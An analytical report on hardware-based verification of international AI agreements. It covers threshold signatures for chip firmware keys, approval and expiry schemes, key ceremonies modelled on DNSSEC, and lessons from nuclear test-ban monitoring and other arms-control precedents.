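
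The firmware-signing key is the hardest to transfer. If a chip has no spare slot for a new key, the parties could install firmware that requires a second signature before it accepts an update. But the hardware would still accept any firmware the maker had signed, so an owner who could write directly to the chip's memory could bypass the second check.

The maker could instead divide its existing private key among several states. The chips would accept their joint signatures, which can look identical to the maker's own. But the maker could not prove that it had not kept a copy of the key.

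Requiring many states to sign makes firmware safer, but operating licences are safer under the opposite rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused.

### How threshold signatures work

Threshold signatures grew out of secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. According to Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, the field developed partly because of fears that a Soviet strike could kill the American leadership and leave nobody able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. With secret sharing, a group of commanders could recover the authorization code together.

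Suppose the secret is the number 7. A dealer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A person with one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the dealer would use a parabola. Real systems apply the same idea to remainders after division by a very large prime number.

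The shares don't have to be equal. In Anderson's example, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can recover the code. States could use a similar arrangement to require signatures from more than one bloc.

Basic secret sharing is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists in one place. With a threshold signature, each holder uses its share to produce part of a signature. The parts combine into one signature that a chip can check against a single public key, without anyone assembling the private key.

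The holders don't need a dealer either. Each can draw its own secret line and give every holder one point on it. When each holder adds up the points it has received, the totals lie on a new line, and no holder knows where that line crosses the axis.

A simpler way to require k of n approvals is for the chip to store a public key for each state and count the valid signatures, which also shows which states approved. Aarne and Petrie would load these public keys into the guarantee processor during device assembly. However, every chip needs a new list when membership changes. Holders of a threshold key can instead issue new shares without changing the chips, though former holders who kept enough old shares could still sign.

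### Approvers, expiry and extensions

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic scheme for changing the rules in flexHEG chips, in which every approver, a state or bloc, must sign each change. An update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless the owner has installed a newer one. A majority of approvers can extend the current version.

Suppose five approvers sign an update on January 1 that expires on April 1. They then negotiate a lower limit on training, but one refuses to sign. Without an extension, chips in all five states would lock on April 1. If three approvers sign an extension to July 1, the chips keep running under the old limit, so the state that refused has blocked the lower limit but can't shut down everyone's chips.

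Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with expiry periods of perhaps one month, so that approvers can correct early mistakes quickly, and lengthening the periods as the firmware becomes more reliable.

Extensions are also risky if a single approver can grant them. A state could sign a stricter update in public, then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. Requiring a majority to approve extensions makes this harder. Other states could also request attestations of which version the chips are running, but the cheating state might claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

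Requiring every approver to sign protects states from rules aimed at them, but the approver most willing to accept risk then decides how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers also slows decisions, so smaller states could join as a bloc with one shared signature.

Instead of locking when an update expires, chips could also fall back on a permanent set of basic rules. Owners could still run small or previously approved computations, so a deadlock would cause less harm. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early devices.

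### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

In an agreement based on verification, chips only produce evidence. If the evidence shows a violation, or a state stops providing it, it is up to the other states to respond, probably by ending their own compliance. In an agreement with enforced rules, the chip blocks forbidden computations, such as a large training run without the required safety tests. Petrie and colleagues note that the power to set such rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

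To leave an agreement with enforced rules, a state would have to manufacture new chips, which would give others time to react. But writing a program that recognizes every dangerous computation may be impossible, because the danger often depends on how people use the result.

One-sided failure is a more serious problem. If one state secretly found a way around the rules, it could refuse to sign the repair and leave its rivals' chips restricted. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they discovered the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, if it was enough to control the risks.

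In a simplified version of their model, a fast response can remove the incentive to break the agreement. Suppose each state values the existing balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the first state to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, its expected value is 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, so breaking the agreement is better for it than keeping it unless the race brings at least an 11% risk of catastrophe. If rivals can react fast enough to cut the chance of winning to 65%, the expected value falls to 0.975, and keeping the agreement is better even without that risk.

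Verification still requires joint control of firmware, because altered firmware could produce false reports. It doesn't require licences or updates that lock the chip when they expire, so a deadlock would leave chips running old firmware. That is a problem if the firmware has a security flaw, but it is much less damaging than a worldwide shutdown.

### Choosing how many signatures to require

In a k-of-n vote, a state needs more than n − k votes to block a change. If a change needs five of seven votes, a state with two votes cannot stop the other five, so it needs three to block the change. Aarne and Petrie write "at least" n − k, which is one vote too few.

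They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change. Otherwise, other states could approve a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

A higher threshold makes forgery harder and deadlock more likely. Suppose five states each hold one share. Each has a 5% chance of losing control of its share to an attacker and a 5% chance of refusing to sign. If all these events are independent and all five signatures are required:

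chance of forgery = 0.05⁵ ≈ 3 in 10 million

chance of deadlock = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

If the 5% chance of refusal applied to each quarterly update, a five-of-five rule would have a 64% chance of at least one deadlock in a year. Aarne and Petrie's scheme reduces the damage from a deadlock. A forged rule would still need all five signatures, but the chips would lock only if at least three states also refused an extension. However, the old rules might stay in force for a long time.

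These figures assume that the states would act independently, which they wouldn't. Anderson describes how the US Air Force made the same mistake with nuclear weapons. Five people who each miss a problem one time in ten will all miss it one time in 100,000 only if their errors are independent. In 2007, airmen mistakenly loaded six missiles with live warheads onto a plane, and nobody noticed for 36 hours. Five separate checks should have caught the error, but people skipped steps and relied on each other.

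Approvers might sign firmware without reading the code, each assuming that another state had read it. To prevent this, every state could build the firmware from its source code and compare the resulting fingerprint before signing.

States also have political reasons to act together. Suppose three of the five are close allies that always make the same choice and suffer the same security failures. Under a three-of-five rule, the chances of forgery and deadlock both rise from 0.1% to 5%, so the three allies provide little more protection than one state would. Requiring all five to sign lowers the chance of forgery to about 1 in 8,000 but raises the chance of deadlock to 14%.

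Shared equipment can be just as damaging. If there is a 1% chance that a single flaw exposes every state's share, no threshold can bring the risk of forgery below 1%. The holders should use security devices from different makers and require signatures from more than one bloc.

### Simmons's work on treaty monitoring

Rival governments faced a similar problem when they considered placing seismic sensors on each other's territory to detect nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons worked on it at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He called the country where the sensor would be placed the host and the country receiving its data the monitor. The monitor feared that the host would forge the readings, and the host feared that the readings would contain hidden messages.

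A secret key known only to the sensor and the monitor would prevent forgery, but the host could not read the messages. If the host received the key in advance, it could forge them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise in which the host receives each key after the transmission. The host has to trust the monitor until it gets the key, which could be too long if the message is large.

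Public-key cryptography removes the delay. The host gets a key that lets it read a message before passing it on but does not let it create one. A data centre owner could inspect a chip's attestation in the same way before the attestation left the building.

The monitor could also forge a reading to accuse the host falsely, or a state could disown a real message. Anderson explains that a government could say the official in charge of the key had defected. The solution was to have the device generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

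Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes a way to combine two or more authentication channels, with each party trusting only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require every party's cooperation, and the evidence can convince an outside arbiter. An equivalent report from an AI chip would need a valid signature from each bloc's processor. Simmons dealt only with manipulation of the data, so the parties would still need to know that the sensor, or the chip's counter, was measuring the right thing.

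### How a valid signature can hide a message

In 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union count American missiles without finding out where they were. The plan would have moved 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one signed bit, showing whether a missile was there. Researchers found that the signature could carry additional, hidden bits. Ten would be enough to identify the silo, which would have exposed the missiles to attack.

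The trick works with signature methods that use a new random number for each signature. The signer tries different random numbers until the signature contains the desired bits. Hiding ten bits takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can make very quickly. The host sees a valid signature on the agreed message and cannot tell that it hides anything.

Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, reports that the capacity of these channels grew from a couple of bits to potentially a couple of hundred per signature in the most popular signature methods. Two such signatures could leak a 256-bit encryption key. Leaking an AI model this way would take far longer, but a spy might need only the key that protects it.

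Anderson's remedy is a signature method that leaves the signer no random choice. The host can't see what random number a sealed device used, so it must be able to confirm this from the signature itself. A method that allows exactly one valid signature for each message would meet this requirement.

Desmedt (1988) proposed another answer in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, with the host as an "active warden". The sender and receiver exchange questions and answers to prove that a message is genuine. The host mixes its own random numbers into the exchange, which destroys hidden messages without letting the host forge genuine ones. The method needs several exchanges, and Desmedt considered his version for ordinary signatures less practical.

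Desmedt also warned that a sender could hide information in the timing of messages. A host could remove these signals by delaying each reply randomly, but with ping-based location verification, that would also make the chip's location less certain. The parties could limit the leak by keeping timed replies very short and infrequent and sending longer reports separately.

The international network that monitors for nuclear tests uses many of these ideas. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how each station generates its private key inside a security token and sends only the public key to the treaty organization's certificate authority. The organization's international data centre and the national data centres check the signatures. If a signature fails, the international data centre does not use the data it covers to detect events.

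Operators must also sign remote commands, and switches report whether anyone has opened the equipment vault. Analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. The network shows that states can rely on a joint certificate authority. But its signature method, ECDSA, normally uses a random number for each signature, so states that feared leaks from AI data centres might want a stricter method.

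### The internet's root key ceremonies

The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into network addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can detect false answers. These signatures all ultimately depend on one root key managed by ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names.

ICANN uses the key in formal ceremonies that outsiders attend. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a community representative who takes part, explains that the public process is meant to build trust. The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering.

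Slides by Ondřej Filip, another participant, describe the arrangements. Staff hold four ceremonies a year, alternating between sites in Virginia and California, and record them on video. Two groups of seven crypto officers control access to the devices, and seven people hold shares for recovery. At least three officers must attend each ceremony. IANA, the ICANN service that operates the key, provides access to the scripts, logs and independent audits through *DNSSEC Information*.

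These ceremonies are a good model for making a procedure visible, but a weaker one for sharing power between rivals. According to the hosting company Stackscale, three of seven smart cards activate a signing device. The device holds the complete key, so this is not a threshold signature. Both sites are in the United States, and the officers are volunteers rather than representatives of rival states. For AI chips, each state would probably want to keep its share of the key on its own territory.

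### Handing over the keys

The parties would first list every signing key, including backups and test keys, along with who can use it and which chips accept it. A mistake at the organization that runs Germany's .de addresses shows why this matters. According to *Final DNS Outage of 5 May 2026* (2026), a software error during a routine key change made most of its signatures invalid and disrupted access for about three hours. Patch Day Alert's *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem, not a patch you missed* (2026) reports that three devices each used a different key, but only one of the keys was public. Monitoring systems detected the problem, but the alerts were not handled correctly. Checking signatures from every device before publication could have caught the error.

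In a joint key ceremony, delegations would inspect the equipment, generate the new key in shares, and take their shares home. They could borrow a method from the test-ban talks, in which one side supplied several identical devices and the other chose which to take apart and which to use. Each delegation should also commit to its random contribution before seeing the others', so that the last delegation cannot influence the result. The delegations would then sign test firmware and check it on chips from every maker before publishing the joint public key.

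For a fixed period, the chipmaker and the joint holders would both sign every firmware release. New chips would require both signatures. Older ones might check only the maker's, but the same release would work on all of them. Double signing would show whether the joint holders could approve urgent repairs on time before anyone relied on them alone. It would also add another possible deadlock, since the maker could still block a release.

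In DNSSEC's latest key change, by contrast, systems accepted both the old and new keys for months, but only one key signed at a time. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many systems learn to accept a new key by observing it for a time in records signed with the current key. ICANN published the latest key on January 11, 2025, but did not use it for signing until October 11, 2026. According to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the old key was due to stop signing that day.

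This is a useful precedent for handing over a key slowly, but it relies on the old key being trustworthy. An untrustworthy chipmaker could use its old key to introduce a secret replacement as well as the agreed one. If their hardware allows it, chips should therefore accept a new key only when both the maker and the joint holders approve it.

**Retirement of the old key.** The parties would disable the maker's key only once nearly all chips had accepted the new one. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the DNS systems providing data had accepted its new key. At a 5% failure rate, about 1 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips would lack the new key. Some might simply be in storage, so their owners would need an approved way to update them later.

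ICANN's changes have caused few problems. It postponed the first from October 2017 to October 2018, partly because early data on readiness was hard to interpret. Two weeks after the change, ICANN (2018) had heard of only a handful of affected systems and two internet providers with outages. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the second change went as planned in October 2026, though ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, three months after the change.

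The parties should agree in advance on what would make them delay retiring the old key. When ICANN consulted on a later change to the root key's algorithm, critics pointed out that it had not set criteria for adjusting the schedule. ICANN (2026) decided to proceed but promised to publish them. Chips need even clearer rules, because nobody can restore a key after burning the fuse that disables it. Chips without spare key slots would need to keep the old key, so the parties would have to verify those chips by other means.

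The parties would need a recovery plan for lost key shares, stolen keys, failed updates and states that leave. ICANN's experience shows how ordinary problems can interrupt a handover. The pandemic disrupted its preparations for a second key change. Slides published by nog.fi say ICANN later abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the hardware that held it had reached the end of its life. ICANN generated another in 2024. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, describes preparing for several outcomes during the change, including an emergency withdrawal of the new key.

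For AI chips, the holders could create a reserve key at the original ceremony and store its shares separately. They could also let a majority approve an emergency repair that expires after two weeks. But any alternative to the normal approval process gives attackers another way in. If normal updates need five signatures and emergency repairs need only three, an attacker with three shares could disguise a change to the rules as a repair. Recovery powers should be as narrow as the hardware can enforce, perhaps limited to restoring an earlier version that all the approvers signed.

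## How arms control turned national monitoring into shared systems

Rival states have built joint monitoring systems from equipment that each had first installed for its own use, though they have not yet shared control of a commercial chip. The closest precedent is the detection of nuclear tests. Getting from an expert group to a treaty took twenty years, and the states kept ownership of their stations and the right to judge the evidence themselves. Attempts to share aircraft, satellites and intelligence had more mixed results.

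### National seismic stations

Seismometers can record vibrations from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a small explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. In 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to study how to verify a test ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. Some unexplained events would still have needed an inspection. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year, and American experts expected about 100.

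The partial test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because governments had no satisfactory way to verify a ban on them. Nobody built the proposed posts, and countries developed their own stations instead. The United States set up a network of 125 stations in more than 60 countries. A National Academies panel later noted that the host countries had contributed substantially to the network.

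In 1968 the United States and Norway agreed to build a large seismic array, a group of seismometers whose combined signals reveal weaker vibrations than a single instrument can. Norway's geology was well suited to recording Soviet nuclear tests. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the array, Norwegian institutions built and ran it, and the agreement allowed them to share the data openly. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, scientists at the institute that grew up around the array, tells its history. After the Cold War, researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that it had registered every test, according to the Oslo peace research institute PRIO.

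In 1992 the Russian newspaper Izvestiya revealed that Soviet scientists had set off a small nuclear device in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. NORSAR's staff searched their archive and found that the automatic detector had picked up the explosion, but an analyst had left it out of the bulletin because the signal was poor. The institute normally kept raw recordings for only a year, so nobody could analyse the signal again. A body that collected data from chips would also have to decide how long to keep it.

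### The Group of Scientific Experts

On July 22, 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which Sweden had proposed. Governments nominated the members, mostly seismologists. Their job was to design a way for countries to exchange seismic data, not to negotiate a test ban. Every report needed unanimous agreement.

In 1978 the group proposed linking more than 50 observatories. Each would routinely send a summary of every signal it detected, including its arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording, called a waveform, only when another country asked about a particular event. The summaries were short enough for the telex lines of the time. The group then ran three worldwide tests.

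| Test | Dates | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 15 to December 14, 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Summaries | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Second | April 22 to June 9, 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Summaries and sections of waveform | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | Arlington |

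The Soviet Union and its allies were cautious about sharing more until July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The Soviet ambassador then proposed exchanging full waveforms. Soviet experts also began attending workshops outside Geneva, and several visited the Norwegian arrays in 1987.

In the second test, four centres processed the data and had to merge their lists of events. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that this was so complex that the experts decided a single centre would be better. By then the end of the Cold War had removed old objections to sending continuous data, and the members accepted an American offer to host the centre.

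The United States paid for the centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Other countries paid for their own stations, and some helped their neighbours. *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3* (Mykkeltveit, 1996) describes how Norway connected existing stations in other countries to the centre. According to Ringdal (1996), the system had to handle about ten times as much data as any earlier seismic monitoring system.

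The third test also showed how often the system made mistakes. North and Stead, who worked at the centre, write that analysts rejected about half of the events the software listed and had to add about a tenth of the events in the final list themselves. In 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently and disagreed mainly about events near the limit of detection. A trial of chip checks among allies could produce similar figures.

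### The Joint Verification Experiment

While the experts in Geneva worked on a global network, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and some Americans suspected that Soviet tests were well over the limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the renegotiation from 1982 to 1990 over how to verify this treaty and a related one.

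Geology caused much of the suspicion. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs a large share of the seismic energy, while the older, more stable rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size.

In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They planned two explosions, one at each country's test site, which both sides would measure on the spot. The Nevada test took place on August 17, 1988, and the Semipalatinsk test on September 14. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million.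 The article also quotes a participant who had never seen Soviet data on explosive yields or geology.

The two explosions were of similar size, but a Norwegian array measured their magnitudes as 5.1 and 6.9. Each one-point increase on this scale means waves ten times as large, so a difference of 1.8 means waves about 60 times as large. NORSAR's scientists had already developed a method that used another type of seismic wave, and its estimate put the Soviet explosion within the treaty limit. Ringdal and colleagues consider their method more accurate than the traditional one. They are judging their own work, but the experiment did provide a known explosion for testing measurements from distant stations.

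The American government mainly wanted to show that its on-site method, CORRTEX, worked without being intrusive. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), it argued that the Soviet Union should now accept routine use of the method. The two sides agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after they signed it.

Two states could run a similar experiment with AI chips. Each would carry out an agreed training run in one of its own data centres while engineers from the other side measured power use and network traffic. Chips from different makers use different amounts of power for the same work, just as the same explosion produces different seismic signals in different types of rock. Measuring these differences together would make the two sides less likely to mistake them for cheating.

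### How national stations entered the International Monitoring System

Negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994 and drew heavily on the experts' work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996. It provides for an International Monitoring System of 16 laboratories and 321 stations, 170 of which are seismic. The other stations detect sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material.

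Many of the seismic stations already existed. By August 1995 the experts had agreed on a list of 50 primary stations, according to Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995). The primary stations send data continuously, while 120 auxiliary stations supply it on request to help locate an event. Most of the primary stations had taken part in the third test, so the negotiators knew how well those stations worked.

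Politics still affected the list. Russia complained in January 1996 that the network would monitor its Arctic test site better than the American one in Nevada, and proposed new stations at the test sites of all five recognized nuclear powers. The five powers agreed to improve coverage near the Nevada and Chinese sites, and reduced two other stations to auxiliary status to keep the total at 50. India objected to the treaty and refused to have any of its four proposed stations listed, so the final text marks their places "to be determined".

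The treaty puts the system under the authority of a technical secretariat in Vienna, but the host states own and operate the stations. The member-funded organization pays to build and run most types of station. For auxiliary seismic stations, it pays mainly for upgrades, authentication and data transmission, so the hosts pay most of the running costs. A state that pays for a new station itself can recover the cost through a reduction of up to half its dues each year.

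Every member has the right to all the signed data, raw and processed. The data centre lists events and can screen out those that look natural, but the secretariat is not allowed to say whether a state has broken the treaty. Members decide that for themselves, which is hard for countries with few seismologists.

States also kept much of their monitoring outside the shared system. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty from the American view, national technical means include satellites, ships, aircraft and even seismic stations of the same type as the shared ones. Norway entered only one of its two arrays in the south of the country. Negotiators considered a shared satellite system but found it far too expensive, and many delegations preferred to leave satellites to individual states.

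Some states wanted to exclude national technical means as evidence because only a few countries had good ones, but the United States insisted on including them. Under the compromise in the treaty text published by the CTBTO, a state can base a request for an on-site inspection on shared data, its own technical information or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must approve the inspection. A state might hesitate to use its best evidence because showing it to the council could reveal what its satellites can see.

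Members can also offer extra stations as "cooperating national facilities". The data centre uses these only when a member asks for help with a disputed event. States can therefore share more data in a dispute without committing every station permanently. Chip owners might accept a similar arrangement for their most sensitive data centres.

NORSAR's array became the first certified station in 2000, and 303 facilities were certified by late 2021. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. These include the United States and China, which have not ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. The monitoring works anyway, but the organization can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

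Arrangements outside the treaty have less protection. In 1992 NORSAR and a Russian institute set up a small array at Apatity, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, and began to exchange data. In 2020 new Russian regulations banned sending waveforms to foreign organizations, so NORSAR lost access to the data.

### Open Skies

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military facilities and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet government saw the offer as a cover for spying and refused. The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory the next year and soon developed reconnaissance satellites.

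President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, when both superpowers had satellites and Soviet policy had changed. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002, more than 46 years after Eisenhower's offer.

Each member of the Open Skies Treaty had to accept a set number of unarmed observation flights over its whole territory. The observing state used its own aircraft or borrowed one, unless the observed state insisted on supplying the plane. Experts from all the parties could examine the aircraft and sensors before certifying them. The cameras could show details no smaller than about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Representatives of the observed state flew on board, both states received the images, and any other member could buy a copy.

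These limits made the images less useful to the United States, which had better ones from satellites. But smaller countries could get evidence they had helped collect, and show it to others without exposing a secret source. A chip verification system could have the same advantage over national intelligence, even if its evidence was less detailed.

The certification rule also slowed upgrades. Members spent years moving from film to digital cameras, and in 2018 the United States briefly refused to certify the digital equipment on a new Russian aircraft. If every state had to approve each new chip model, a similar dispute could last for much of the chip's useful life.

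The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share images with the United States, was not satisfied with their answers, and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members, but without the two countries whose rivalry was the main reason for it.

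### The SALT I rule on national monitoring

The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences without shared equipment or inspections. Each side used its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, to check the other's compliance. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. Each country paid for its own systems and kept the raw data to itself.

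This was much quicker than building a shared system. The talks began in November 1969 and took about two and a half years. The rule also let both governments avoid discussing their satellites openly. The United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

The rule worked because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that monitoring without the other side's cooperation can show its activities in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power supplies, but is of limited use for checking computation. A ban on hiding large data centres would still be an easy early step, because it would require no access to chips, keys or company records.

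### France's satellite agency proposal

In May 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at a United Nations special session on disarmament. The agency would have begun by analysing images from national satellites, then built its own receiving stations, and finally launched its own satellites. Its members would have shared the cost. A group of UN experts reported in 1981 that the plan was technically feasible and would cost less than 1% of the world's annual military spending.

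The United States and the Soviet Union opposed the agency, and without their satellite images even its first stage would have had little to analyze. They had reason to protect their monopoly on these images, because the agency might have revealed how good their satellites were and would have let other governments challenge their accounts of what the images showed.

The GSE prepared its first report in time for the same UN session. Its plan survived partly because it required much less than the satellite agency did. Many countries already had seismic stations, scientists already exchanged earthquake data, and summaries of signals revealed few secrets. The plan also left every station under national control, whereas the agency would eventually have owned satellites that could observe any member.

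### Intelligence supplied to the IAEA

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, has no spies or reconnaissance satellites of its own, but its statute invites members to supply information they think would help. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that their routine visits to declared sites had missed. The agency then became much more willing to use intelligence from states.

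A government usually passes information to a small group of officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency, after deciding what to include and how much to reveal about its source. The agency compares the information with inspection results, commercial satellite images and information from other states. It may then ask the suspected state for an explanation or for access to a site. In 1993, for example, American satellite images helped persuade the agency's board to support the agency's demand to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

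Critics object that the states with the best intelligence can steer the agency towards their rivals. The information these states provide may also be wrong. In 2003 the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency found that they were forged and reported this to the UN Security Council in March. It could do this because it had the documents themselves and checked them independently.

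The dispute over Iran was harder to settle. In 2005 the agency received documents about alleged weapons research, which Iran dismissed as fabrications. Iran also complained that it could not examine the originals, and the agency said its suppliers had not let it hand over copies of some of the material. By 2011 the agency had information from more than ten states and judged the material credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003.

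The most defensible practice is to treat national intelligence as a lead and base any finding on something inspectors can check. Refusing it would make secret sites much easier to hide, but using it as proof would let one government accuse another with evidence that nobody else could test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise warns that national intelligence is harder for third parties to verify.

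The IAEA also took over a national inspection system. In the 1950s the United States sold nuclear material and equipment under bilateral agreements that let American inspectors check how buyers used them. From 1963, starting with Japan, the United States transferred this work to the IAEA through three-way agreements. Owners kept their plants, while the agency paid for its own inspectors and received the records they needed. Turning national export checks on chips into international ones would closely resemble this transfer, although most early transfers covered only the buyers' plants.

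### Why test monitoring got further

| Case | Who paid | Who owned the equipment | Who saw the raw data | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban monitoring | National governments at first, with the United States funding the trial centre; later all members | Host states | Every member | 20 years from expert group to treaty |
| Joint Verification Experiment | The two governments | Each team brought its own instruments | Both teams | About a year to prepare, then two years until the treaty took effect |
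| Open Skies | Member governments | Individual states | Both sides of each flight, and any member that bought a copy | 37 years from offer to treaty, then 10 until it took effect |
| SALT I rule | Each side | Each side | Only the side that collected it | Two and a half years of talks |
| Satellite agency | Members, under the plan | States at first, then the agency | The agency, under the plan | Never began |
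| Intelligence for the IAEA | The supplying state | The supplying state | The supplier, and agency staff in part | Ten years from first documents to conclusion on Iran |
| Transfer of nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, for its inspectors | Plant owners | IAEA inspectors | Six years from the agency's founding to the first transfer |

The quickest arrangement in the table, SALT I, involved no sharing. Test monitoring got further than the others largely because the data was not very sensitive and the experts could widen the exchange gradually, from summaries to full recordings. They changed the design after each test. When governments were ready to negotiate a ban, they had a working system to copy.

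It is hard to say how much credit the experts deserve, partly because most of the detailed accounts of the group's success come from people who took part. Their first plan was ready in 1978, but the Soviet Union did not support full data exchange until 1986, and that change came from Moscow. Good preparation let governments move quickly once relations improved, but it doesn't seem to have done much by itself to improve them.

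Politics also shaped where the data centres were located. During the Cold War, Moscow and Arlington each had one, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. A single centre in the United States became acceptable only after the Cold War, and the permanent one went to Vienna. If the United States and China each ran a verifier on the same chip data, merging the results would be awkward, as it was in 1991, but the disagreements would show where the specification was unclear.

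American funding also mattered. The United States had paid for much of the seismic research, mainly to monitor Soviet tests, and later gave the trial centre's software to the organization in Vienna. A government that funded chip verification to catch smugglers could make a similar contribution.

States can set up an expert group before they agree on a treaty. Brazil and Norway have proposed such a group for nuclear disarmament, inspired by the GSE. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, it would develop approaches to verification without designing a particular system. A group on chips could start with similarly modest aims, such as comparing test methods, though it would have much less time.

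### Where chips differ

A nuclear explosion sends signals across borders whether or not the responsible state cooperates. India refused to host any of the treaty's stations, yet the network detected its testing in 1998. An AI training run produces no comparable signal. If a state withdrew its chips from a verification system, others would have to rely on satellites, spies and estimates of power use.

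Governments or public research institutes ran most of the seismic stations, so a government could usually commit them to a treaty by its own decision. Companies own most AI chips and would bear much of the cost and inconvenience of checks. The test-ban treaty requires each member to have a national authority that deals with the treaty's organization and other members. A chip agreement could use the same arrangement, with each authority collecting reports from companies under national law. Other states would then need a way to check that an authority was not protecting its own country's industry.

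**Short product lives.** Norway's large array was complete in 1970, received new equipment in the early 1990s, and entered the treaty system in 2000. If AI chips last about five years, owners would replace them four times during a period as long as the GSE's 20 years of work. The GSE's third technical test alone lasted about as long as one generation of chips. This is another reason to standardize the reports and tests and let the hardware change.

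**Commercial secrets.** Scientists anywhere can study a seismic recording without learning much about the country that made it. But detailed data from an AI chip could expose a company's model, training data or code, which may be worth billions of dollars and have military uses. Harack and colleagues call this the tradeoff between transparency and security. They propose analysing sensitive data in a data centre that both sides have verified, using methods that keep the contents private.

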